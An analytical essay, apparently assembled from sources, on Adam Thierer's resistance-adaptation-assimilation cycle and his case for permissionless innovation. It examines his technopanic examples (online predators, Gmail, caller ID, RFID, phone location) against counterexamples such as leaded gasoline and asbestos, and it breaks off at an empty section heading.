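# Adam Thierer's cycle of technology adaptation, from resistance to assimilation, and its use in AI policy

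## Technology panics and the case against precaution, 2011 to 2013

Adam Thierer is an American technology policy analyst who argues that governments should not restrict a new technology before anyone has shown that it does serious harm. Much of his case rests on a historical pattern, the adaptation cycle. People typically resist a new technology at first, then gradually adapt to it, and finally assimilate it into ordinary life. His argument also claims that the outcome is good and that law should therefore wait, but evidence that people adapt does not by itself support either claim.

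Thierer has spent his career at think tanks, most of which favor free markets. The R Street Institute's profile *Adam Thierer* lists work at the Adam Smith Institute, the Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute, the presidency of the Progress and Freedom Foundation, and twelve years at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. He joined R Street, in Washington, in 2022, and was still there in November 2026, when he co-wrote *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026). Much of his early material comes from the field of online safety, and he sat on two commissions on the subject, one at Harvard and one that Congress created.

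Thierer frames his writing on the subject around two opposing defaults. The precautionary principle, as Thierer uses the term, is the rule that public policy should keep people from using an innovation until its developers prove that it will do no harm. Permissionless innovation is the rule that people may experiment freely unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. The think tank ITIF's biography *Adam Thierer* describes his whole policy vision as rooted in permissionless innovation.

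Defenders of precaution often support a weaker rule than the one Thierer attacks. At the United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, governments agreed only that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. A regulator who follows this version has to weigh costs and need not demand proof of safety, so an argument that refutes the stronger rule may not refute this one.

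### A rough count of panics

Thierer wrote about panics before he turned to adaptation. In a February 2011 blog essay, he listed notable American scares since the 1980s: music lyrics and videos, violent video games, internet pornography, browser cookies, violence on television and in films, online predators, cyberwar and, most recently, advertisers' tracking of web users. By his rough count, a new one arrived every three to five years. He thought that new panics tended to displace old ones and that they were arriving faster, which perhaps made each scare shorter and milder than the last.

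He admitted that none of this could be scientific, because panics have no clear beginning or end and there is no standard measure of their severity. The list is also limited to fears he already considered overblown, a weakness he did not raise, although he granted that legitimate worries lay behind some of them. Finding out how often alarm about technology is mistaken would require listing every alarm of the period, including those that turned out to be right.

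### From fear appeal to fear cycle

The essay grew into a Mercatus working paper of February 2012 and then into a long law journal article, which Thierer called the culmination of all his work on the subject when he announced it in *Technopanics paper published in Minn Jour of Law Science Tech* (2013). The article opens with the logic of frightening people. Thierer (2013), in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, takes the structure of a "fear appeal" from Douglas Walton, a theorist of argument. It has two premises and a conclusion:

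- Here is a situation that you fear.
- If you do A, that situation will come about.
- So you should not do A.

One of his main examples is the Deleting Online Predators Act of 2006, a bill from the early years of the social network MySpace. It would have required schools and libraries that receive federal discounts on internet service to block minors from commercial social networking sites and chat rooms. Schools could lift the block for supervised educational use, and libraries could do so with a parent's permission. In Walton's form, the argument for the bill was that predators are lurking everywhere online and could reach and abuse children who use social networking sites. Parents should therefore keep their children off those sites, the argument concluded, and perhaps lawmakers should restrict access too.

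Thierer is too quick to call arguments of this kind logical fallacies, since a warning not to touch a live wire has the same form. Their worth depends on whether the premises are true and whether the remedy fits the danger. His detailed objections, which use violent video games as the example, are empirical. The evidence of harm may be thin, other causes such as a child's upbringing may be at work, children differ in how they react, and a milder remedy than a ban may exist. The economist Lynne Kiesling, in *How Fear Affects Policy*, a sympathetic response to the working paper, reads these objections as four ways a fear can turn out to be a myth.

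The strongest objection to the predator bill is probably that its remedy did not fit the problem. The Congressional Record's *Deleting Online Predators Act of 2006* (2006) contains the floor debate of 26 July 2006, in which Representative Bart Stupak pointed out that six hearings with 38 witnesses had produced no mention of online exploitation as a problem in schools or libraries. Other members placed the danger in bedrooms and basements, which the bill did not cover. The American Library Association objected that the bill would block the sites in the places where librarians could teach children to use them safely. In support of the bill, its co-author Mark Kirk described two men who had molested teenagers they met online, and two teachers in his part of Illinois whom prosecutors had charged with using school computers to arrange the abuse of students.

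Thierer uses the term "technopanic" for an intense public, political and academic response to the arrival or use of a medium or technology, especially by the young. It occurs when a fear appeal takes hold of a whole society. The idea is a variant of "moral panic", which the sociologist Stanley Cohen described in the 1970s as a moment when a group or condition comes to be seen as a threat to society's values, and editors, bishops and politicians rally to defend them. Thierer considers a panic genuine when people try first to demonize a technology and then to control it.

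Thierer considers threat inflation, a concept he borrows from the study of foreign policy, the most crucial device in every technopanic. The political scientists Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall define it as describing a danger as larger or more urgent than "a disinterested analysis would justify". Applying this definition requires a disinterested analysis, which is sometimes available. In November 2011, newspapers reported that Russian hackers had knocked out a water pump in Springfield, Illinois, and a congressman called the incident a wake-up call. Federal investigators then found that a contractor had logged in to check the system while on a trip to Russia, and that the pump had failed for an unrelated reason.

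The predator case is less clear-cut. Fred Upton, who managed the bill on the House floor, said that 50,000 predators were prowling for children online at any given moment and that one child in five on the internet had received unwanted sexual solicitations. Thierer answers with a 2002 Justice Department study, which classed only 115 of an estimated 150,200 child abductions, less than a tenth of one percent, as stereotypical kidnappings by a stranger. He concedes that the survey is old and has flaws, but the bigger problem is that it counts kidnappings, while the bill's supporters spoke mainly of solicitation and of adults who lure teenagers to a meeting. A count published before MySpace existed cannot show how often that happened. He has better support in danah boyd's 2008 dissertation on teenagers and social networks, which described the myths and realities of the risk as "completely disconnected".

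Thierer uses the term "fear cycle" for the process by which media, advocates, researchers and politicians keep a panic going by reinforcing one another's alarm, intentionally or not. He bases it on the "Moral Panic Wheel", which the psychologist Christopher Ferguson drew to explain the scare over violent video games. In Ferguson's account, no single party causes a panic. Some researchers have staked their reputations on finding harm, and funders are more willing to pay for studies of a problem than for studies that may find nothing to worry about. Journalists report the most negative results because those sell to an anxious public. Politicians then take up the issue so that voters see them acting. Thierer adds the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's observation that people caught in such a cascade amplify the signal that is influencing them.

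Most of these elements were present in 2006. The bill's sponsor, Michael Fitzpatrick, offered the television series "To Catch a Predator" as visual evidence, and Upton remarked on how much concern he heard on talk radio and in the news. Fitzpatrick also cited a rise in reports of child pornography from 3,267 in 1998 to 106,119 in 2004. Those figures came from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Thierer argues elsewhere in the article that the center has an incentive to inflate threats because its revenue grows with them. Meanwhile, some vendors of age-verification software were pressing lawmakers to make their product compulsory. John Dingell, the senior Democrat on the responsible committee, told the House that the bill was a "political placebo" and that he would hold his nose and vote for it. The House passed it 410 to 15, according to the Women's Congressional Policy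 Institute's *House Approves Online Predators Bill* (2006), but it died in the Senate.

Dingell's position is good evidence for the cycle, since it shows how a legislator can help a measure along while expecting nothing from it. The wheel cannot distinguish a panic from a justified alarm, however, because news of a real danger also reaches the public through researchers, reporters and politicians who have something to gain from it. The wheel shows who passes the message to whom, but not whether the message is true.

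### Why panics pass

Thierer says the predator panic "eventually ran its course", though some of the fears stayed in the public mind. He is much less sure why it ended. In 2011 he wanted to credit education and awareness, but leaned toward what he called a more cynical explanation, that newer panics had crowded out the old one. In the law journal article he offers several guesses about why panics end. Technology may change so fast that the conditions for any one panic soon disappear. New fears may push out old ones, or the media and elites may get bored. People also "may simply learn to accommodate" the change. Thierer calls the question "ripe for future study".

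Only the guess about accommodation involves adaptation. If a scare ends because reporters have found a newer one, we can't tell from its end whether the danger was real or whether anyone learned to live with it, because an unsolved problem can drop out of the news as easily as an imaginary one. So the regular fading of panics did not by itself show that people adapt. Thierer still had to show that accommodation ended the panics, and the adaptation cycle he set out in 2014 is his attempt to do so.

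### Hammers, uranium and the responses between

Thierer already had one part of the cycle. The article ranks the ways a society can respond to technological risk on a "risk response continuum", from most to least restrictive. The predator dispute provides an example of each response.

| Response | What it involves | In the dispute over social networks |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Bans, censorship, suppression of a technology | Blocking the sites in schools and libraries |
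| Anticipatory regulation | Licensing, restrictive defaults, other preemptive controls | Compulsory age verification, which many state attorneys general endorsed |
| Resiliency | Education, labeling, transparency, tools that let people protect themselves | Lessons in safe use, parental controls |
| Adaptation | Trial and error, experience, coping habits, social norms | Families and teenagers working out their own rules |

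Thierer puts the hammer at the far end. People smash their fingers with hammers and occasionally use them to kill, yet governments require no license, course or permit for them. People learn to handle them responsibly, partly from their own mistakes. Uranium is at the opposite end. Most citizens may not possess it because free access could lead to catastrophic destruction, and Thierer accepts that prohibition may be the right answer in this case. He regards both as extreme cases and writes that most real disputes are over whether to choose anticipatory regulation or resiliency.

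That last remark limits what his attack on precaution can achieve. In the article he associates the precautionary principle with prohibition, and his strongest arguments are against a "rigid" or "absolute" form of it. Sunstein, whom he quotes, objects that an innovator can never meet a burden of proving that no harm will occur. This is a serious objection to a ban that lasts until someone proves safety, but it has much less force against the measures legislators more often consider, such as labeling rules, safety standards and licenses with conditions that an applicant can meet.

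In *Journalists, Technopanics & the Risk Response Continuum* (2012), Thierer also used the continuum to make a prediction. He wrote that societies often turn first to bans and rules but "usually migrate down" to resiliency and adaptation, sometimes because these prove more sensible or cheaper, and sometimes only after several failed attempts at control. This is an early form of the adaptation cycle. He appealed to centuries of experience but did not count cases. He added that adaptation is not usually the right strategy at the outset, and that telling people to get over it will not work in the short term, even if they eventually will. Resiliency measures are supposed to help them in the meantime.

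The predator bill fits the prediction only in part. Congress did not enact the ban, and none of the similar access restrictions that states considered became law. But the Children's Internet Protection Act, a federal statute, already required subsidized schools and libraries to filter obscene and harmful images, and Stupak told the House that many of them were blocking MySpace on their own initiative. The bill itself mixed restriction with education, since it would also have had the Federal Trade Commission issue warnings and build an information website for parents. Thierer allows for such hybrids, but they make it hard to credit a good outcome to adaptation alone when regulation was in force throughout.

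Thierer relies on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's 1988 book *Searching for Safety* to explain why a society should prefer the lower end of the continuum. Wildavsky contrasted trial and error with "trial without error", his description of what precaution demands. If people may not act until they know how things will turn out, they can never act. Less obviously, precaution also undermines safety, because existing hazards go on doing harm and a rule that makes new things harder to try also makes it harder to find out how to reduce those hazards. A new drug has side effects, for example, but going without it can also harm patients. Wildavsky argued that repeated trials leave a society with more wealth, more knowledge and more ways of coping, which make it more resilient against dangers that nobody foresaw.

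Thierer uses playgrounds as an example of the point. Administrators removed tall climbing frames because they feared injuries and lawsuits, but he cites research which found that children hurt in a fall before the age of nine were less likely to fear heights as teenagers. The finding is suggestive at best, since bold children may both climb more and fear heights less, but it illustrates his idea that small failures teach people to handle larger risks.

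The mechanism depends on failures staying small. Thierer quotes the economist Tim Harford, who says that adapting requires confidence that failure will be "a cost we will be able to bear". Thierer's own example of a harm nobody could bear is uranium. Yet his general rule is that regulation or prohibition must rest on "evidence of clear harm or market failure". His case for keeping uranium out of private hands rests on how bad the worst outcome could be, and does not require such evidence about each new owner. The article gives no test for when a technology is enough like uranium for the same reasoning to apply.

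## The cycle set out in "Permissionless Innovation", 2014

In the spring of 2013 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, asked for comments on the "Internet of Things" (everyday objects with sensors and an internet connection). In *Privacy and Security Implications of the Internet of Things*, Thierer (2013) predicted that attitudes toward these devices would follow "a familiar cycle", and gave the telephone and the camera as precedents. He repeated the passage almost unchanged in the fourth chapter, "Taking Adaptation Seriously", of *Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer, 2014), a short book from the Mercatus Center. The cycle typically has three stages: "initial resistance, gradual adaptation, and then eventual assimilation".

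Resistance may be mild awkwardness or a full technopanic. During adaptation, people find what Thierer calls coping mechanisms, new norms or creative fixes. By assimilation, the technology is an ordinary part of life, and many people consider it essential. Thierer gives no test for when one stage ends and the next begins, and the only typical length he gives is "fairly short order".

He is also inconsistent about how often people complete the cycle. Within a few pages he writes both that people adapted "in almost every case" and that they did so "more often than not", which could mean a bare majority. The difference matters to regulators because the exceptions may be the cases that do the most damage. In 2014 he wrote that his examples "prove" the point, but in the revised edition of *Permissionless Innovation* (2016) he wrote that they "illustrate" it.

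### Three stages and the place of resignation

A four-stage version of the cycle, with resignation as a separate stage, is a paraphrase. Thierer kept to three stages in the 2016 edition, and the same three appear in the Mercatus Center's *The Internet of Things and Wearable Technology*, a summary of one of his studies. Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn of ITIF devised a four-stage "privacy panic cycle", and Thierer has borrowed its terms, but it has no resignation stage either. *Time to stop panicking about artificial intelligence* (Hagemann, 2017) lists its stages as trusted beginnings, rising panic, deflating fears and moving on. The New Zealand Privacy Commissioner's *Panic in Privacy City* explains that, in Castro and McQuinn's account, fear subsides because the worst cases generally don't happen. Thierer puts more weight on people's ability to adjust.

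Thierer's description of adapting includes some resignation. In "Muddling Through", an essay from June 2014, he calls himself an intensely private person and admits that sometimes "there's just no escaping the pervasive reach" of modern technologies, but says he puts up with the downsides because there are generally more upsides. He thus gives one reason for resignation and another for approval. Someone who saw only that he carried a smartphone could not tell which reason had moved him, and the same is true of everyone else he counts as having adapted.

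### Six cases

The evidence in the 2014 chapter is six short case histories. The mildest is the telephone, for which Thierer relies on an article by Keith Collins in the online magazine *Slate*. People found the telephone so odd that the first telephone book, in 1878, had to include instructions to answer with "Ahoy" and say "That is all" before hanging up. They adjusted quickly because the device was too useful to give up over some social awkwardness, and because they could get used to it at home. A century later, mobile phones brought the awkwardness into public places, and people adjusted to that too.

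The camera drew a more serious complaint in 1890, when Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis protested in "The Right to Privacy" that "instantaneous photographs and newspaper enterprise" had invaded private and domestic life. Thierer considers the article, published in the *Harvard Law Review*, the most important essay ever written on privacy law. By his account, attitudes changed quite rapidly as photography became part of everyday experience, and people developed a new etiquette to deal with those who used cameras to intrude. In "Muddling Through", however, he adds that smartphones, drones and wearable cameras keep raising new problems, and that "there's never going to be an end to this adjustment process". If so, assimilation is not quite an end state, because a society can adapt to one kind of camera and then start the cycle again with the next.

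The other four cases are more recent, and all of them concern personal data:

- **Caller ID.** In the 1990s the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, and others wanted the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to have callers' numbers hidden unless the callers chose to show them. The only evidence of adaptation that Thierer gives is that the feature is now routine on phones.
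- **RFID tags.** These small radio chips identify an object to a nearby reader. In the early 2000s privacy advocates feared that they would allow real-time tracking of people's movements, and some critics compared them to the biblical mark of the beast. Legislators in several states introduced bills, none of which passed, according to Thierer, and the panic largely faded within a few years.
- **Gmail.** Google launched its free email service in 2004 and paid for it with advertisements matched to keywords in each message. Privacy advocates objected that Google would be reading users' mail, and pushed for restrictions. By mid-2012 Google reported 425 million active users. Thierer concludes that users "adapted their privacy expectations" in return for free service, generous storage and better search.
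- **Phone location services.** In the spring of 2011 Apple and Google came under fire because iPhones and Android phones were retaining location data. Thierer calls the concern greatly overblown. Phones need some of this data to work, he writes, nobody was sharing it with others, and worried users could turn tracking off.

The last case is a weaker example because at least part of the complaint was sound. One of Thierer's own footnotes cites a *Wired* article whose author pointed out that there was no known reason to keep a phone's entire location history in an unencrypted file.

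Thierer treats all six as examples of adaptation, but the fears ended in different ways. In the RFID and phone location cases, he argues mainly that the danger had been exaggerated, which would leave people with little to adapt to. With Gmail, he thinks users lowered their expectations to fit the service. The camera is the only case where he describes people developing rules against misuse of the technology itself. These differences matter because an exaggerated fear is a reason to doubt the next alarm, whereas users who lowered their expectations may still have lost something real. The Gmail figure can't settle whether they did, because it measures how many people used the service, not what they thought of it. It also leaves out everyone who wrote to a Gmail address without having agreed to the bargain.

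The sample is also narrow. All six are information technologies that survived, and the main harms at issue were embarrassment and loss of privacy. The two cases Thierer added in 2016 are similar. In 1858 the *New York Times* complained that the telegraph was "too fast for the truth", and in May 1966 a *Life* cover story warned of cheap bugging devices made possible by the transistor. None of the eight cases shows how people adapt to a technology that could injure many of them at once.

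### How people adapt

In most of these cases, people start working out how to live with a device because they want what it offers. They learn by trial and error, and Thierer argues that this learning, including the mistakes, is valuable in itself. He is applying Wildavsky's argument for resilience to manners and habits.

Much of the adaptation happens through new etiquette. Thierer's examples concern mobile phones, for which etiquette was still developing in the early 2010s. Trains had "quiet cars", cinemas discouraged phone use, and some restaurants offered a discount to customers who handed in their devices. Friends at dinner had also invented "phone stacking", in which everyone puts their phone in a pile in the middle of the table and the first person to touch theirs pays the whole bill.

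Nobody had to pass a law for this, although quiet cars depend on railways setting rules for their own trains. Both examples also involve visible behavior. Diners notice at once when someone reaches for the pile of phones, but they can't see what an app is sending to its maker, so etiquette is likely to be much weaker against that kind of problem.

For less visible problems, Thierer looks to advocates and the press. Common Sense Media, which reviews entertainment for parents, encouraged private rating systems for video games and built its own. The Parents Television Council gives a seal of approval to advertisers that support only programs it considers suitable for families, and encourages parents to write to advertisers that don't. Thierer expects privacy groups to gain similar influence over both "legal enactments" and company standards. One of the groups he names is EPIC, which had fought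 over caller ID, so he treats EPIC as both a source of resistance and a check on abuse in different parts of the chapter. If pressure from advocates helps make a technology tolerable, resistance is part of adaptation, and a society without it might adapt less well.

People can also protect themselves with browser controls for cookies, tools that block some kinds of data collection, and the privacy settings that most large social networks and search engines offer. Thierer wants governments to teach people about these tools, as the Federal Trade Commission does through its OnGuard Online program.

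Thierer's account includes a role for law, though it comes last. In both "Muddling Through" and the 2016 edition, he writes that solutions to the really hard problems sometimes include "legal remedies to rectify serious harms". For drones, he suggests that courts hold operators liable for the damage they cause. For wearable cameras, he points to "Peeping Tom" laws and to privacy torts, which allow victims to sue. He opposes new regulation introduced before harm occurs. Courts may therefore contribute to a successful adaptation of the kind he describes.

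### Heaven, Hell and Prevail

"Muddling Through" places the cycle within a larger view of history, which Thierer takes from the science writer Joel Garreau. In *Radical Evolution* (2005), Garreau sorted stories about the technological future into three scenarios. In "Heaven", technology drives history relentlessly and almost entirely for the better, conquering disease and poverty. In "Hell", people use it for extreme evil and it threatens humanity with extinction. In "Prevail", people muddle through extraordinary circumstances because they "shape and adapt" technology in directions nobody had planned.

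In 2010 Thierer had sorted writers into optimists and pessimists, a division he later called crude. He rejects the Heaven scenario because its believers are prone to irrational exuberance and promise an end to want and suffering. He answers the Hell scenario with Garreau's remark that people have long predicted the end of the world, and that no such prediction "has yet borne fruit". The Prevail scenario appeals to him because it allows for disruption and still explains why people keep absorbing new technologies. He finds a mechanism for it in an essay by John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who argued that society and technology develop together, each driving and restraining the other.

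The failure of past doomsday predictions is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction. Every such prediction on record must have failed, however large the risk was. The record does count against people who predicted smaller disasters by specific dates. Garreau also presents Prevail as a possibility rather than a forecast, writing that growing problems do not rule out that solutions "might" be growing to match them.

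Thierer's essay also fits the Prevail scenario imperfectly. In that scenario people shape their tools, and he insists that adaptation is not passive. He quotes an article on the stigma around Google Glass, a pair of computerized glasses, whose author warned that public perception can decide whether a technology succeeds. Yet he also writes that some social adaptation is inevitable and that law "can only slightly slow" it. Legislation is one way people shape technology, and he doesn't explain why it has so much less effect than public ridicule.

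### The argument in steps

Thierer does not number his premises, but the argument in the book and the essay comes to roughly this:

1. **Historical:** In almost every case, people who at first resisted a new technology later adapted to it and assimilated it.
2. **Historical:** They did so mainly through experience, social norms and practical tools, and lawmakers did not block the technologies in advance.
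3. **Predictive:** People will probably adapt to the next technologies in the same way.
4. **Predictive:** Early restrictions would cost more, in lost benefits and lost learning, than dealing with harms as they appear.
5. **Moral:** What people gain from assimilating a technology is worth what they lose.
6. **Moral:** People should be free to experiment, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to stop them.
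7. **Conclusion:** Governments should not restrict new technologies in advance, and should deal with concrete harms only if and when they appear.

The six cases bear mainly on the two historical premises. The prediction that people will adapt again follows only if the next technology resembles the earlier ones in the ways that made adaptation possible, such as giving people time to learn and causing damage they can repair.

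Most of the policy conclusion depends on the fourth premise, about costs, which case histories of assimilation can't establish. Thierer offers separate evidence for it, including the case of Free World Dialup, an American internet telephone service that asked the FCC to confirm that it was free of telephone regulation. The FCC took 18 months to agree. Meanwhile, the foreign founders of Skype had gone ahead without asking, and Free World Dialup eventually shut down. Thierer's source is Jonathan Askin, who was the company's lawyer. The delay plainly hurt the company, but customers got internet calls from Skype anyway, so the example is weaker evidence that the public lost much.

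Thierer (2013) also wrote, in *Privacy Reputation in a Post Regulatory World*, that a genie that has left its bottle is "incredibly hard" to put back. This is a reason to doubt that a late attempt at control will work, but equally a reason to act early when the possible harm is serious, because a regulator who waits for proof may have no remedy left.

Thierer is least certain about whether the gains are worth the losses. In 2016 he wrote that "we prevailed and prospered", and he has good evidence that technology in general has made people richer and healthier. But in "Muddling Through", replying to the critic Michael Sacasas, he concedes that people may never agree on a standard for judging particular changes, and may have to settle for "something gained, something lost". This is reasonable for the camera or the smartphone, but it leaves the fifth premise with little support in any single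 case.

### Adaptation as an event and as a policy

Thierer uses "adaptation" in two senses. In the fourth chapter, it is something people do, whether or not anyone planned it. In the fifth, it is the least restrictive of the four responses on his risk response continuum, and a policy that a government can choose. The double meaning makes the history seem to support the policy more directly than it does. If people have always adapted, a policy called "adaptation" sounds like a decision to let them carry on as usual.

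But people also adapt to restrictions. Many American drivers resented the seat belt laws that states began to pass in the 1980s, and most now buckle up without thinking about it. They went through the same cycle of resistance, adaptation and assimilation, but in response to a regulation instead of an invention. Since people would probably get used to either policy, their ability to adapt doesn't give a government a reason to choose one over the other.

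Adaptation can also distort the choice. According to *Privacy Nicks* (2024), a law review article on surveillance, repeated small intrusions accustom people to being watched, and "with acclimation comes resignation". American law defines privacy violations partly by what people expect. As their expectations fall, practices that would once have seemed outrageous become lawful and unremarkable, and lawmakers come to see them as reasonable. Thierer's Gmail users, who "adapted their privacy expectations", fit this pattern as well as they fit his own. He counts the change as a success, but under the reasoning in *Privacy Nicks* it could be part of the injury.

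Thierer's wording at the start of the fourth chapter is more careful than his conclusion. He writes that if adaptation is extremely likely, "there is even less reason" to restrict experiments in advance, which implies that he has other reasons to oppose such restrictions. In the preface to the 2016 edition, he adds that permissionless innovation is "not an absolutist position", and that precaution may sometimes be necessary if a rigorous comparison of benefits and costs supports it. In such a comparison, people's ability to adapt would lower the estimate of a technology's harm, by an amount that would depend on the technology and on what people had to give up to adapt.

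## Objections and the later history of the examples, 2014 onwards

### Getting used to a harm

In the spring of 2014, while Thierer was still planning "Muddling Through", the technology critic Michael Sacasas posted *10 Points of Unsolicited Advice for Tech Writers*. Sacasas (2014) told writers not to cite historical parallels as if they settled present concerns. He also warned that getting used to changes "does not prove that the changes were inconsequential or benign". A reader commented that people can adapt to losing a leg, by making crutches or learning to hop, but that this does not make the loss desirable.

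Thierer replied four days after the list appeared, in *A short response to Michael Sacasas on advice for tech writers* (2014). He said he entirely agreed with the warning and objected only to stopping there. He argued that how people adapt deserves serious study because they do it so regularly, and that what they learn from living through a change may be valuable in itself. Whether the change was worth it is a separate question, and in this reply he first offered the truce of "something gained, something lost".

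Sacasas accepted most of this in *A Reply to Adam Thierer*, but argued that some knowledge, such as what people learn about themselves from a tragedy, is valuable and still not worth choosing, and he would not force others to acquire it. He also distinguished taking a risk from imposing one on somebody else, particularly when the people who suffer the damage stand to gain least. Thierer's argument about learning works best when the same person takes the risk, learns the lesson and enjoys the benefit, as a child on a climbing frame does, and much less well for people who live beside a chemical plant.

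Thierer could answer with Wildavsky's point that restrictions impose risks too. A patient who dies while a regulator considers a new drug did not choose the delay. This answer is good where the benefits are large and go to many people, but weaker for, say, tracking shoppers. He could also point to the courts, which can make whoever causes a harm pay for it. But victims may have trouble collecting when the harm takes years to appear. Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, facing claims from sick workers. The trust that took over its liabilities has for most of its existence paid claimants a tenth or less of the value it assigns to their claims.

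### Technologies missing from the sample

Leaded gasoline, which is not among Thierer's examples, went through the same three stages and turned out badly. It went on sale in the United States in 1923. In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, newspapers wrote about "loony gas", and New York City and several other places banned the fuel. The manufacturer suspended sales in 1925 while a committee appointed by the Surgeon General investigated. The committee found no good grounds for prohibition, sales resumed in 1926, and drivers used the fuel for half a century without thinking much about it.

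Meanwhile the lead was damaging children's brains. The United States began to phase out leaded gasoline in the 1970s and banned it in road vehicles from 1996. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, average blood lead in Americans fell by 78 percent, in large part because refiners were taking lead out of gasoline. Drivers had used leaded gasoline for decades without learning of the danger from experience, because nobody can see lead in exhaust fumes or notice that a child has lost a few IQ points. Researchers needed laboratory work and population studies to find the harm, and regulation was needed to reduce it.

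Thierer could reply that the deaths of five workers were evidence of harm, so his rule would have let officials act in 1924. This holds for the factories, which did adopt new precautions, but the later dispute was over the public's ordinary exposure on the street. Robert Kehoe, the industry's leading medical adviser, held that leaded gasoline should stay on sale unless someone demonstrated that it was injuring the public. For decades, the industry paid for most of the research that might have shown such injury. Putting the burden of proof on critics, as permissionless innovation does, helped to keep the fuel on the market.

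Asbestos is a different problem because it spread without much panic. Builders put it in schools, homes and ships, and manufacturers put it in brake linings. A British factory inspector reported in 1898 that the dust was injuring workers, but the cancers it causes typically take decades to appear, and Britain did not ban the last common form until 1999. A history of technology panics will tend to miss cases like this, where people worried too little.

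Resistance to Google Glass prevailed, at least for a time. ITIF cites a finding that seven in ten consumers would not use the glasses because of privacy concerns. Google stopped selling them to the public in January 2015, probably partly because they cost 1,500 dollars and had few obvious uses. Camera glasses later came back, and by February 2025 the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica had sold two million of the pairs it makes with Meta. These have a small light that shows when the camera is recording.

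A defender of the cycle could therefore say that Glass was only an early setback. This may be right, but if the failure of one product can count as the first stage in the success of another, it is hard to see what would count as an exception, and Thierer does not say. A fair test would start with every technology that was causing alarm in a given year, follow them for a fixed period, say twenty years, and measure how many people use each one and how many object to it. The cycle would fail if people had rejected a large share of these technologies by the end, or if they used them as much as ever and objected just as strongly.

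Castro and McQuinn of ITIF made something like a forecast in 2015. According to New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner, they put facial recognition and behavioral advertising (ads based on a person's online activity) near the peak of public fear, with fear of fitness trackers and drones still rising. Fitness trackers have since become ordinary. The record for facial recognition is mixed. Millions of people unlock their phones with their faces, but San Francisco barred its police from using the technology in 2019, and in 2021 Facebook shut down its photo-tagging system and said it would delete the face templates of more than a billion people. Behavioral advertising is widespread, but most Americans still dislike the data collection behind it.

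There is better evidence for one part of the mechanism, Thierer's claim that familiarity calms people. *What I Didn't Grow Up With Is Dangerous*, a psychology paper on complaints about the young, reports that personal experience with a new technology reduces the belief that it corrupts youth. It also notes that it would be hard today to find anyone who complains about the corrupting influence of books. This evidence does not show that people were wrong to worry, since familiarity also calmed people about leaded gasoline, which was harmful.

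### What law and alarm contributed

In his six cases, Thierer mostly credits people who adjusted by themselves. Legislators, regulators and lawsuits played a larger part than he describes in the later history of these cases, and in some of the earlier history too. Even the telephone, his mildest case, had a privacy problem that manners could not solve, and in 1934 Congress made it illegal to intercept a call and divulge what was said.

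The important event for the camera was a 1902 ruling by New York's highest court, twelve years after Warren and Brandeis's article. A flour company had printed the portrait of a young woman, Abigail Roberson, on about 25,000 advertising posters without asking her. The court ruled against her by four votes to three because it could find no right to privacy in the law, but it observed that the legislature was free to create one. In 1903 the legislature made it a misdemeanor to use a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent, and gave victims a right to sue. The statute did not restrict the taking of photographs, so much was still left to etiquette.

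The history of caller ID supports Thierer's argument less well. EPIC and its allies lost their campaign to have numbers hidden by default. But federal rules that took effect in December 1995 require phone companies to hide a caller's number on interstate calls, free of charge, when the caller dials star 67. People therefore got used to caller ID while they had a legal right to hide their numbers, so we can't tell from its popularity how they would have felt about it without that right.

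Thierer's statement that none of the state RFID bills passed is too sweeping. Wisconsin in 2006 and California in 2007 banned forcing anyone to have a chip implanted. In 2008 California and Washington criminalized some kinds of secret reading of chips in identity documents. He may have meant only bills about tags on ordinary goods, which these laws did not cover. Some proposals did go too far. *Socio-technical context for insertable devices* describes an attempt by Skip Daly, a Nevada legislator, to ban even voluntary implants because of unfounded fears of tracking.

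In June 2017, when Gmail had more than 1.2 billion users, Google announced that it would stop scanning their messages to personalize advertisements. It said that it wanted to bring the free service into line with the paid version for businesses, whose mail it already did not use for this purpose. Google was also defending a class action on behalf of people without Gmail accounts who had written to Gmail users. Nobody outside the company can say how much the lawsuit or the years of criticism influenced the decision, but Google was able to keep offering Gmail for free without this scanning.

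Of Thierer's examples, phone location has held up worst. Apple responded to the 2011 scare within weeks, with a software update that kept much less location data on the phone and deleted it when the user turned location services off. But Thierer's assurance that worried users could turn tracking off has proved less reliable. In November 2022 Google agreed to pay $391.5 million to 40 states whose attorneys general accused it of misleading users about this since at least 2014. People who switched off a setting called "Location History" could still have their movements recorded through a second setting, which was on by default. Google said the case concerned outdated policies it had already changed.

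Thierer can reasonably reply that much of this law is the kind he favors. New York acted after a court had turned away an identifiable victim, and the attorneys general used existing consumer protection law against a specific deception. This reply does not apply to caller ID or chip implants. Officials limited both without waiting for a record of serious injury, and both technologies survived well. On Thierer's own continuum, such limits are closer to anticipatory regulation than to adaptation.

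The same disagreement appears in the response to ITIF's 2015 report, *The Privacy Panic Cycle*. Castro and McQuinn blamed the panics on exaggerated claims by privacy advocates, and traced the pattern from the portable Kodak camera of 1888 to commercial drones. They argued that the panics do harm, since frightened consumers put off buying useful products and American officials had delayed smart meters and electronic identification partly because advocates objected.

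Tim Henwood, writing for the Privacy Commissioner that November, replied that Castro and McQuinn had ignored how each scare helps make later products more private, because companies learn where the dangers are and design around them. He mentioned the security researchers who had recently taken control of a Jeep after years of unheeded warnings. If Henwood is right, the absence of a predicted disaster is poor evidence that the prediction was foolish, because the warning may have prevented the disaster.

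Henwood gave no measure of how often this happens, and a company may fix a product for its own reasons, but Apple's 2011 update is a fairly clear example. Castro conceded part of the point. According to ITIF's *When Should We Hit the Panic Button on Privacy Concerns?*, he said at the launch event that privacy advocates have an important role in identifying harm to consumers, and urged them to concentrate on harms that had already occurred. Thierer, who was on the panel, suggested that advocates and policymakers needed a better way to decide when to press the "panic button". Neither he nor Castro seems to have proposed one there, beyond waiting for clear harm.

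### Acceptance and resignation

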